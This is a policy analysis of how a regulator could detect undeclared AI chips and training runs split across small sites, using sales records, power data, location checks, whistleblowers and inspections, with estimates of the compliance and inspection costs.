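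Coded reports could ease the conflict between customer privacy and the need to detect training runs split across small rentals. Operators would report these rentals under a code for the customer's ultimate owner, using the same code across all operators. The regulator could add up each code's chip-hours without seeing names, then obtain the name behind any code whose total approached the legal limit. New York's law similarly let home-rental websites replace hosts' account numbers with a consistent anonymous identifier. An independent body would have to issue the codes and check who owned each customer, because otherwise a developer with ten convincing shell companies would receive ten codes.

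## Finding chips and sites that were never declared

A register contains only what people file, and someone planning a prohibited training run has a strong reason not to file. A regulator therefore needs evidence that does not depend on the owner's honesty. The table lists the main sources of such evidence, with rough estimates of the smallest site each could reveal.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Smallest site | Common false alarms |
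|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Chips that somebody bought and nobody registered | Any size, but without a location | Chips in transit, exempt small owners |
| Electricity meters | A large, steady load | About 1,000 H100s | Cold stores, cryptocurrency mines |
| Satellite images | Cooling units and substations | About 10,000 H100s | Factories, ordinary data centers |
| Location checks | A chip that is silent or in the wrong region | One chip | Broken or idle chips |
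| Whistleblowers | A site and its purpose | Any site with staff | Grudges, misunderstandings |
| Financial records | Purchases, loans and rent | A few hundred H100s | Legitimate new companies |

### Comparing sales with the register

Chip, memory and server makers all know what they shipped, so officials can apply the balance equation from nuclear material accounting to a whole country's chips. If companies have sold 5 million AI chips in the country, and owners have since exported 800,000 and destroyed 200,000 under supervision, the register should list 4 million. If it lists 3.9 million, 100,000 chips are missing, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a month.

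That difference is only a lead, because if small owners don't have to register, 20,000 of them with five chips each would explain all of it. Officials learn more by breaking the difference down by buyer. They can then visit a company that bought 3,000 chips, registered none and no longer answers its phone before they follow up with a laboratory that is four chips short.

A manufacturer could also understate its production. Each H100 contains five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a company that received 5 million stacks could have made at most a million H100s. If it reports 700,000, it should be able to show the unused stacks or the rejected chips.

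Factory records show how many chips were made more reliably than who ended up owning them. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC would have known how many chips it made, but not who was really buying them.

Smuggling under US export controls gives some idea of how many chips governments can miss when they rely on sales records. A 2025 CNAS study estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to work from court cases, news reports and resale listings. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund values the 140,000 chips at $5 billion to $7 billion. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in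 three weeks. Even 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

CSIS cites a much higher figure of over a million Nvidia chips reaching China through gray markets since October 2022. The two figures are not comparable, because those were chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the export rules and could legally sell in China for much of that period.

### Electricity, cooling and heat

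A data center's power supply is harder to hide than its purchase records. A new connection of tens of megawatts usually takes years to plan and leaves behind applications, permits and a substation. But rules for large power users tend to apply only above a high threshold. A 2025 Texas law, for example, applies to new connections of 75 megawatts or more, enough to run nearly 59,000 H100s, not counting cooling. To find smaller clusters, a regulator would need meter readings from many ordinary businesses.

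A busy cluster draws about 1.3 megawatts per 1,000 H100s around the clock, whereas an office uses less power at night. Cold stores and some factories also draw steady power. Bitcoin mines are the hardest to tell apart from AI clusters because they are also buildings full of hot computers, although their specialized chips can't train AI models. An ordinary meter records use every 15 minutes or every hour, too slowly to detect the once-a-second power swings of a large training run.

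Epoch AI's database of frontier data centers is a working example of monitoring from public information. When it opened in November 2025, it covered 13 of the largest American sites, which by Epoch AI's estimate had about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. The researchers find a site through news reports, permits and company statements, then count its cooling units in satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so they can roughly estimate the site's power use from its cooling capacity, and its number of chips from its power use. A 100-megawatt site that uses 23 megawatts for cooling and other equipment could run about 60,000 H100s.

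The estimate is rough because operators install spare cooling and newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI usually knows a site's address before it looks at the images, so the method is better at measuring known sites than at discovering secret ones.

A site with fewer than about 10,000 H100s can look from above like any warehouse or factory with large air conditioners. With fewer than about 1,000, its power use also looks ordinary, since a big hospital draws about as much. A hundred H100s use less power than a large supermarket. A larger cluster can escape notice if it shares a site with a heavy power user. Ten thousand H100s would add 13 megawatts before cooling, which the operator of a steel mill drawing 100 megawatts might explain as a new furnace.

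Thermal images are of limited help in finding undeclared sites. The American Landsat satellites measure heat in squares 100 meters across. The midday sun delivers up to about 10 megawatts to a square of that size, so the much smaller heat output of a cluster of 1,000 H100s would hardly show, except perhaps at night. Aircraft and drones see more detail, and officials could probably use them without a warrant over a business, though not over a home. But thermal images don't show what is producing the heat. In May 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit after a drone detected a lot of heat. They expected a cannabis farm but found about 100 computers mining bitcoin.

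### Location checks

When a chip signs a random message to prove its identity, the server that sent the message can also time the reply to learn roughly how far away the chip is. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so:

greatest possible distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server after one millisecond, it is at most 150 kilometers from that server. It is normally much closer, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, cables take detours, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Several servers in different cities can narrow the area further.

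Virtual private networks, proxies and artificial delays all slow the reply in these checks, so they can make a chip look farther away but never closer. Critics cited by CSIS are therefore only partly right that an owner could use them to fool the checks. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing needs at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Stealing the private key is a more serious attack, because the thief can then answer from a small device next to the server.

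Location checks suit export controls better than a national training ban. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the figure at about 50 miles. Either is usually accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or China. But a circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,250 square miles, so an owner could move 1,000 chips from a registered data center to a warehouse ten miles away and still pass the checks.

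Chips may also send no signal for innocent reasons. Some data centers have no internet connection for security reasons, and CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. At the 5% annual failure rate that CNAS estimated for the A100, 50,000 out of a million chips would stop sending signals each year because they had failed. A regulator should concentrate on chips that send no signal and that their owners have not reported as broken, stored or offline.

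Nvidia already has a tool for this called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require non-US cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips to use the tool. It covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia gave no starting date, and Voltgrid News reports that the signed replies work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the H100. A US regulator would gain little from the requirement because American cloud companies are exempt.

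### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Act is not yet law, but it has a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

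The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every advanced chip that leaves the country. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), inspections or statements by companies could satisfy the requirement instead of a signal from the chip.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, which an owner could prepare for, and that it allows a year where the original bill allowed only 180 days. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the wording supports both complaints. The committee's version would also allow but not require the Commerce Department to log where each advanced chip goes after export and who ends up using it. Rehman wants to make that log mandatory. It would then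 be a register of exported chips, but it would not cover chips that stayed in the United States.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks need only a software update and reveal less than the power and temperature readings that operators already collect. Companies would hold the location data and alert officials only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That would protect privacy, but a regulator looking for undeclared chips would need the data itself. The bill, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), adds that better detection of smuggling could let the United States loosen export limits for friendly countries.

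Nvidia has summed up its objections as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill requires nothing that could disable a chip, and that location software could not read a customer's data. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it hard to argue that location checks are impossible.

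The concern about foreign customers' trust is more persuasive. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. CSIS warns that tracking features could lead foreign buyers to choose suppliers they see as more neutral. This would matter less for a domestic register, because buyers would face the same rule whichever company's chips they bought. Resellers also worry about delays. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), one executive called the new safeguards "another hurdle" for honest customers in Malaysia, but said their company would use the tool if it helped them get chips.

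### Paying whistleblowers

An insider can tell a regulator what the chips are doing, which meters and satellites can't show. The US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards people whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, paying them 10% to 30% of what the government collects. In fiscal year 2024 the commission received almost 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people. Awards usually come years after the tip, so these numbers don't give a success rate, but the commission clearly has to sort through many tips for each one that leads to an award.

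The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar program for export control violations. Informants could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to New Kerala's *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports* (2026). The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026. The legislation tracker Congress Docket shows that the House received it the next day and has held it at the desk, meaning no committee has taken it up. Its page *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) shows that the House's own version left committee in April. Neither version is among the three chip bills that Faisal lists for the defense package, and both will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress acts.

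Rewarding informants with a share of fines works only if the fines are large. If the share is 10 to 30 percent, an engineer would risk a career for at most $3,000 under the Defense Production Act, which caps fines at $10,000. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act's proposed fine of $1 million a day, an informant would receive $3 million to $9 million for reporting a 30-day violation. A secret developer might have no money left by the time officials catch it, so a chip law should let the regulator pay rewards from a general fund.

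Rewards for reporting undeclared chips or sites should be open to engineers and also to electricians, freight agents and landlords, who may be the only outsiders who know that a plain building is full of servers. Rewards are least useful against one person with a hundred chips, because there are no employees to report them.

### Financial records

A thousand H100s cost about $30 million, and their electricity costs about $900,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Payments of that size pass through banks, which must report suspicious transactions to the US Treasury. Since 2023, the Treasury and Commerce departments have asked banks to mark reports of suspected export evasion with a common code, and a chip regulator could ask for its own code. Cloud companies also often borrow against their chips, and American lenders record their claims on the chips in public state registers, so officials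 could look for chips that serve as collateral but are missing from the chip register.

Investigators follow up on few of the suspicious activity reports that banks file, about 4% according to a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute. The institute is a bank trade group that wants lighter reporting duties, so its figure may be too low. Buyers can also divide a purchase among shell companies. CNAS notes that someone can set one up online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it.

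### From two weak signals to a challenge inspection

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site where officials suspect undeclared activity. No single type of evidence described above would normally justify one, but two independent signals can. Suppose a country has 20,000 buildings that draw between 1 and 5 megawatts, and 20 of them contain hidden clusters. If a test of meter readings catches 90% of the hidden clusters and wrongly flags 2% of the other buildings, it produces 18 correct alarms and about 400 false ones. A flagged building then has only about a 4% chance of containing a hidden cluster.

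Officials then check whether anyone connected with each flagged building bought AI chips that are missing from the register. Suppose this second test catches half of the hidden clusters and wrongly flags 1% of innocent buildings. The list would then contain 9 real clusters and 4 innocent buildings, so the chance that a listed building has a cluster would rise to 69%, a strong basis for a warrant. The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Combining a meter reading with a thermal image would help much less, because a bitcoin mine triggers both.

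Nuclear inspectors combined evidence in this way in North Korea. In 1992, the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. American satellite images showed two sites that seemed to contain hidden nuclear waste. In February 1993, the agency demanded to inspect both. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A national regulator has more power than the IAEA, because if it is refused entry it can return with a court order and the police.

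The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member country request a challenge inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 28 years, partly because the request is a public accusation. The treaty's timetable would also be too slow for chips. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, and can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the disputed area. An owner could load 1,000 H100s onto trucks in far less time. Chip inspectors would need to reach the building within hours of the decision to inspect it, and watch its exits while they waited to enter.

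Inspectors need to test some of the chips they find and make an unannounced second visit, because smugglers may stage a site for the first one. CNAS describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. In another case, prosecutors alleged that smugglers set out dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. The first visit to an innocent site can be short, since inspectors can recognize a refrigerated warehouse, for example, in a few minutes.

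## Training split among many small sites

Satellite images, meter readings and thermal cameras work best when many chips are in one place. A site with 12 H100s draws about 15 kilowatts, roughly as much as a dozen American homes, and falls below even the 16-chip registration threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. Forty such sites would matter only if they could train one model together, which was hardly practical until a few years ago.

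### Why training once needed one building

The chips in a training run normally exchange updates to the weights several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The network inside a data center is fast enough for that, but ordinary internet connections are thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights in the usual way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

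Researchers have since found that the chips can communicate much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes the finished model somewhat worse, and the effect increases with the number of sites. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the computation. Extending that trend suggests that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single site for the same result.

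Large companies have a lawful reason to split training, because few places can supply several gigawatts of power. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion weights in two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart and kept over 96% of the speed it had reached in one. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, although Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers first. A regulator therefore can't treat a run as suspicious just because it uses several sites.

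In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish training runs that one organization coordinates from those in which many people contribute chips and nobody is in charge. Only the coordinated runs have an obvious company for regulators to inspect or fine.

### Covenant-72B and the frontier

As of March 2026, the largest publicly announced training run over the internet produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that anyone could join without approval and that at least 70 participants did. Up to 20 contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and they exchanged updates about every 20 minutes. The run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. On a broad test of knowledge, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for a Meta model of similar size from 2023.

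A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 200 times larger. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that frontier training runs used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest training runs conducted over the internet. It also found that the compute used in internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

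Epoch AI thinks a large training run by volunteers is unlikely this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is very different from training AI, so this figure is only a rough guide.

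For a regulator, how close a run comes to the legal limit matters more than how far it is behind the frontier. Covenant-72B used nearly half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft agreement's ban begins. One more year of twentyfold growth would bring such a run to about 10²⁵ FLOP. The gap in capability may also be smaller than a comparison with the largest runs suggests, since IT之家 reports that some of Anthropic's 2026 models took well under 10²⁶ FLOP.

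But a strict register would have covered the sites that trained Covenant-72B. Each participant's eight B200s were about as fast as 18 H100s, so any participant in a country with a threshold of 16 H100 equivalents would have had to register.

### What is uncertain about larger split runs

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modeled large training runs split among sites below proposed registration thresholds and found them feasible at extra cost. The main uncertainty is whether the efficiency estimates hold at larger scale. They come from experiments on models of at most 16 billion weights with at most 16 copies training at once, and Rahman extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times more copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP substantially uncertain.

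The quality of the resulting models is also uncertain. Rahman estimates it with a formula that other researchers fitted to smaller runs, and says the estimate could be too high or too low. A split run could therefore exceed a limit on computation and still produce a weaker model than the same computation would in one building.

Some of Rahman's assumptions favor the developer. One is an ample supply of fresh training data, though the largest runs would need more text than developers have so far gathered from the open web. Another is that a run can last about two years, during which an informant or inspector could expose it. Rahman thinks a shorter run would moderately lower the quality of an illicit model but would not prevent one. Other assumptions are pessimistic about methods that nobody has tested at scale, and Covenant-72B did better than several of them implied.

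Rahman works at MIRI, which published the draft agreement and wants strict limits on AI. That gives Rahman a reason to stress the danger, but the finding also exposes a weakness in MIRI's own draft.

### Adding up chips under common control

The simplest remedy is to apply the registration threshold to all the chips that one person or company owns or controls, instead of to each site. Forty sites with 12 H100s each have 480 chips in total. At 40% utilization, and ignoring the losses from splitting the work, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 61 days. A threshold of 16 chips per site would leave all of them unregistered, but the same threshold for the owner's total would require the owner to file on acquiring the second site.

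Some organizations have many small sites for ordinary reasons. A hospital group might keep 12 H100s at each of 40 clinics to analyze scans. It would have to file one declaration with 40 addresses, a modest burden. Inspectors could give it low priority if its purchases and usage fit that purpose.

Ownership alone is too narrow a test because a developer could lease the chips or pay independent companies to run part of a job. The export rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 adds up data centers that work together. A chip law could similarly treat all sites that exchange updates to one model as a single cluster, whoever owns them.

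Banking law offers a model for punishing deliberate splitting. In the United States, it is a crime to structure a cash transaction, usually by splitting it into smaller ones, to avoid the report that banks must file on sums above $10,000. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares structuring with dividing a training run among cloud companies. Kryś and colleagues warn that such splitting will be hard to detect unless the cloud companies share information.

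A chip law could avoid two problems that the banking offense has had, the first of which concerns intent. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and bought cashier's checks at several banks, each for less than $10,000. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the government had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress changed the law later that year so that prosecutors no longer had to prove such knowledge. A chip law should say from the start that intent to avoid registration is enough to convict.

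The second problem is that officials punished people who had no other crime to hide. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring seizures and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten cases. A company that keeps its sites small to avoid paperwork may likewise have no plan to train a prohibited model. A civil fine would be enough for that company, and the law could reserve prison sentences for people who conceal a prohibited run by splitting it among sites.

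### A memory threshold beside the speed threshold

The second remedy is to count memory as well as speed. During training, a site has to hold the model's weights and intermediate results in its chips' memory, so memory limits the size of the model it can train alone. The ratio of memory to speed varies between chips, so a threshold based only on speed leaves some unregistered sites able to train much larger models than others.

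Rahman proposes registering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its speed is below the threshold. Developers avoiding registration would have to train smaller models or spread each copy of a model across several sites, both of which are less efficient. Rahman estimates that the rule would raise the cost of an illicit run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about half and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. The extra sites may matter more than the extra cost, since each one needs a lease, deliveries and repairs.

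Executive Order 14110 measured clusters only by speed. Rahman says the draft agreement does the same, although one version of Scher and colleagues' 16-chip threshold covers total memory.

Rahman expects little burden on other users because a standard eight-chip server has 640 gigabytes of memory. That is true of an H100 server, but a server with eight B200s has roughly 1,500 gigabytes and would exceed the threshold, though it would have to register anyway because of its speed. Rahman also writes that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would have to register, which contradicts the proposed threshold. Legislators who used the higher figure would lose much of the benefit.

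### Which countermeasures are worth using

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and against governments, and by the burden on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
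| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments, not measurements. The register rates highly partly because split training wastes computation, so a developer needs more chips and has more chips to hide. Officials would also be alerted if many chips stopped responding to location checks at once. But most existing chips lack the security features these checks need, and owners can't always add them later. Rahman expects this gap to last as long as those chips stay in use.

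Whistleblower programs become more useful as the number of sites grows, because more people have to install and repair the equipment. The high rating seems right for a network of hundreds of sites but may be too optimistic for forty small sites in one city, where a few loyal technicians could do all the work.

Rahman's paper rates caps on internet speed as highly effective against private groups in its table but calls them easy to evade in its main text. Either way, the case against caps is strong, because officials would have to limit ordinary households to speeds far below what they have today. Monitoring traffic would be less intrusive but would reveal little, since most traffic is encrypted and officials would see only how much data went where. The regulator would do better to use the traffic records that cloud operators already keep for their own clusters.

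### Why inspectors should visit the sites together

Finding one small site can expose the others, because it may contain contracts, delivery labels, network addresses and technicians' schedules. But closing only that site would barely slow the training. According to Rahman, newer training methods let a run continue when some sites drop out. If inspectors shut one of the forty sites at the start, the 61-day run would take less than two days longer. The visit would also warn the owner, who could erase the logs and move the chips elsewhere.

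Inspectors should therefore use sales records, leases and power bills to find as many linked sites as they can, then enter them all on the same day. French competition officials did this with 56 road-building companies in 1985. Sending two inspectors to each of forty sites would take 80 people, so a national regulator would probably need to borrow staff from other agencies. It would also need a legal basis for entering each address. A judge could reasonably ask why officials think a particular site belongs to the network, and evidence of a shared owner or matching chip purchases could help them answer.

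Training continues while officials prepare. If a whistleblower reports a site 50 days into a 61-day run, officials can't spend a month looking for the others. They might have to enter the sites they know of and ask a court to order the network and storage companies to preserve their records.

Rahman cites American and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear forces as a precedent for challenge inspections. The New START treaty allowed each country up to 18 visits a year to sites the other had declared, until inspections stopped in 2020. Because the sites were declared, this precedent shows that rivals can accept short-notice visits, but not that inspectors can find a hidden network.

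### Shell companies

Suppose each of the forty sites belongs to a different company with 12 H100s. The regulator can add up their holdings only if it knows who is behind the companies. It can't rely on existing American records, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from a law requiring them to report their real owners.

A chip law should make sellers record the real owner even when the buyer is below the registration threshold. Twelve H100s cost about $360,000, so the rule would affect few casual buyers. Officials could then look for companies that share a director, a lender, a delivery agent or a repair firm. An owner with convincing stand-ins might still avoid notice, but lying on a purchase form would be a separate crime, and probably easier to prove than a completed training run.

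### Volunteers who pool their chips

A volunteer project may have no common owner, so the duty to report has to fall on whoever organizes it. Covenant-72B had organizers, and Lidin and colleagues describe its reward system, the commercial storage service through which participants exchanged updates, and a program that scored each participant's work and chose which updates to use. A regulator could require the organizers to report the run's total computation and to stop before it reached the legal limit. It could also get a court order against the storage company.

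A project that accepts strangers is also hard to keep secret. Lidin and colleagues counted participants using a public blockchain, a shared record that anyone can read, and officials could do the same. The record identifies accounts rather than people, and accounts can change hands, so officials would still have to find out who was behind them. An invitation-only group would be less visible but would have fewer chips.

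Some projects aim to remove the organizer, but Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that none had fully achieved this. If one succeeded, nobody could switch off the run, and officials would have to pursue the participants individually. They could reasonably start with those who had the most chips.

Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in pooled training. It could weaken the dominance of a few large companies and let organizations train a model on private data without handing the data over. A law that limited only the total computation of a training run would not restrict smaller pooled projects.

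According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. This argument is persuasive for a very low compute limit, which ordinary computers could reach together, but less so for a high one, because splitting a training run doesn't reduce the computation it needs. The 480 chips that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two months would need almost 17 years to reach 10²⁶.

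### Sites in other countries

If half of the 480 chips were abroad, a domestic count would include only 240, which would need about 122 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own. The law should therefore count a run's total computation wherever it takes place and ban the use of domestic chips in any run above the limit. It could also require owners to declare the chips they control abroad, much as Americans already have to report their foreign bank accounts if the combined balance exceeds $10,000 at any time in the year.

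A national regulator can fine a domestic owner for a false declaration, but its inspectors can't enter a building in another country without that country's permission. Ordinary requests for legal help between countries often take months, so countries with similar laws would need to agree in advance on shared records and same-day inspections.

No such agreement helps if the foreign government is hiding the sites. Rahman rates none of the six countermeasures above medium against a government, which controls its own police and customs records and can punish informants. For countries outside their agreement, Scher and colleagues would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, then use diplomatic pressure and sanctions if the controls failed. Kryś and colleagues agree that export controls remain useful, because a developer who splits a training run still needs just as many chips.

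## What registration and inspection would cost

A register that covers small, linked sites costs more than one that covers only giant data centers. Companies pay to file reports and keep records, and they lose computing time when inspectors interrupt their work. The regulator pays for staff and software. If someone steals the register's data, the theft harms chip owners and possibly the whole country. All of these burdens depend heavily on how many owners have to register.

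### How many owners each threshold reaches

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) listed about 500 AI supercomputers worldwide in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and estimated that these had 10% to 20% of total capacity. They included a system only if it was at least 1% as fast as the fastest one at the time. By March 2025 the fastest had 200,000 chips, so a new system needed the equivalent of about 2,000 of those chips to qualify. Their list is therefore little help in counting owners of 16 chips.

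The largest sites are easier to count. Epoch AI estimates that one data center had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and that about 25 did by mid-June 2026, with about ten owners between them. More have since passed that size, including Meta's Aiken site in November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Allowing for growth and for sites Epoch AI missed, the United States may now have about 40.

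The number of data centers with between 1,000 and 100,000 chips has to be inferred. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, and its *Methodology* estimates that they have 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the untracked sites are as large as the tracked ones, there are about 116 of them. If they are a tenth as large, there are about 1,160. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity on their list. If it also has three-quarters of all sites, tracked and untracked, there are between 160 and 950 American sites, and 500 is a reasonable working figure.

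A threshold of 16 H100s requires more guesswork. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, so about 15 million may be in the United States. If 3% of those belong to owners with 16 to 1,000 chips each, and these owners have an average of 60, there are 7,500 such owners. A share of 1% would give 2,500 owners, and 10% would give 25,000.

| Threshold | Rough US estimate | Who would have to register |
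|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 40 sites, about ten owners | The largest cloud and AI companies |
| 1,000 H100s | 500 sites | Also smaller cloud companies and national laboratories |
| 16 H100s | 8,000 sites | Also universities, hospitals and small firms |

The University of Illinois's Delta supercomputer shows how much the threshold matters. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists it with 440 A100s, which are about as fast as 140 H100s. That is far below the higher threshold but almost nine times the lower one.

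### Filing and record-keeping

The best official estimate of the paperwork comes from the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. In the Federal Register (2024), the department estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined and that at most 15 companies would be above the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or $50,000 a year per company if staff time costs $150 an hour.

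The department's estimate applies only partly to a chip register. It covered answers about cybersecurity and safety tests, which a chip register would not need, and it left out serial numbers and reports on cloud customers. The department also certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses because only companies with "vast computing power" would have to report, but that reason would not apply to a register with a 16-chip threshold.

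Small owners would have much less to report. The NRC estimates that its two stock reports take a small company 4 hours. If a chip declaration took the same time and owners filed it every quarter, each would spend 16 hours a year, or $1,600 at $100 an hour. For 7,500 small owners, the total would be 120,000 hours, or $12 million. That is 24 times as many hours as the Commerce Department estimated.

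The proposed rule would also have required a company that had reported once to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report. A chip register could avoid such unnecessary filings by closing an owner's file as soon as the buyer confirmed receiving the owner's last chips.

Waiting for approval could cost more than filling in forms. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before an owner moved chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, an owner whose 1,000 H100s sat idle for those 14 days would lose $672,000, about 2% of what the chips cost. A company that planned ahead could keep its chips running through the notice period, but one replacing a failed cluster could not.

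### Interruptions during inspections

Most inspection work would not require stopping any chips. Inspectors can walk through a building, read the electricity meter and compare records while customers' jobs keep running. Thorough checks are more disruptive because someone may have to take a server out of service.

At a site with 10,000 H100s, a random sample of 295 chips would be spread over about 266 servers. If each eight-chip server were unavailable for two hours, the operator would lose about $8,500 in rent. The loss would be larger if all 10,000 chips were training one model, because removing a few servers can stop the whole job. A two-hour stop, plus an hour to repeat work done since the last saved copy, would cost $60,000. Inspectors could avoid most of this loss by checking servers that were already idle or awaiting repair, as long as they also checked some servers at random so that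 the operator could not choose the sample.

A forced shutdown would be far more expensive. If each H100 rents for $2 an hour, switching off 10,000 of them for a year would cost $175 million in lost rent. A law should therefore require strong evidence before the regulator orders a shutdown, and compensation if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

### How many inspectors

The number of inspectors a regulator needs is:

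inspectors = sites × visits per year × inspector-days per visit ÷ working days per inspector

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) assumes that an employee spends 1,481 hours a year, or about 185 eight-hour days, on direct work, excluding leave, training and administration. The other numbers in the next table are assumptions: monthly visits to the largest sites, quarterly visits to the middle group, and a visit every five years to small owners.

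| H100s at the site | Sites | Visits per year | Inspector-days per visit | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | 40 | 12 | 20 | 52 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 460 | 4 | 10 | 99 |
| 16 to 1,000 | 7,500 | 0.2 | 2 | 16 |

Inspections would require about 170 inspectors in total. Small owners have 94% of the sites, but these need only a tenth of the inspectors because visits are short and infrequent. Monthly visits to the middle group would take about 200 more people.

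These visits leave little time for examining individual chips. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 thorough checks per inspector per year, checking a yearly sample of 295 chips at each of the 500 larger sites would take almost 150 more inspectors, for a total of about 320. If chips' identities could be verified over a network, most of the extra inspectors would be unnecessary.

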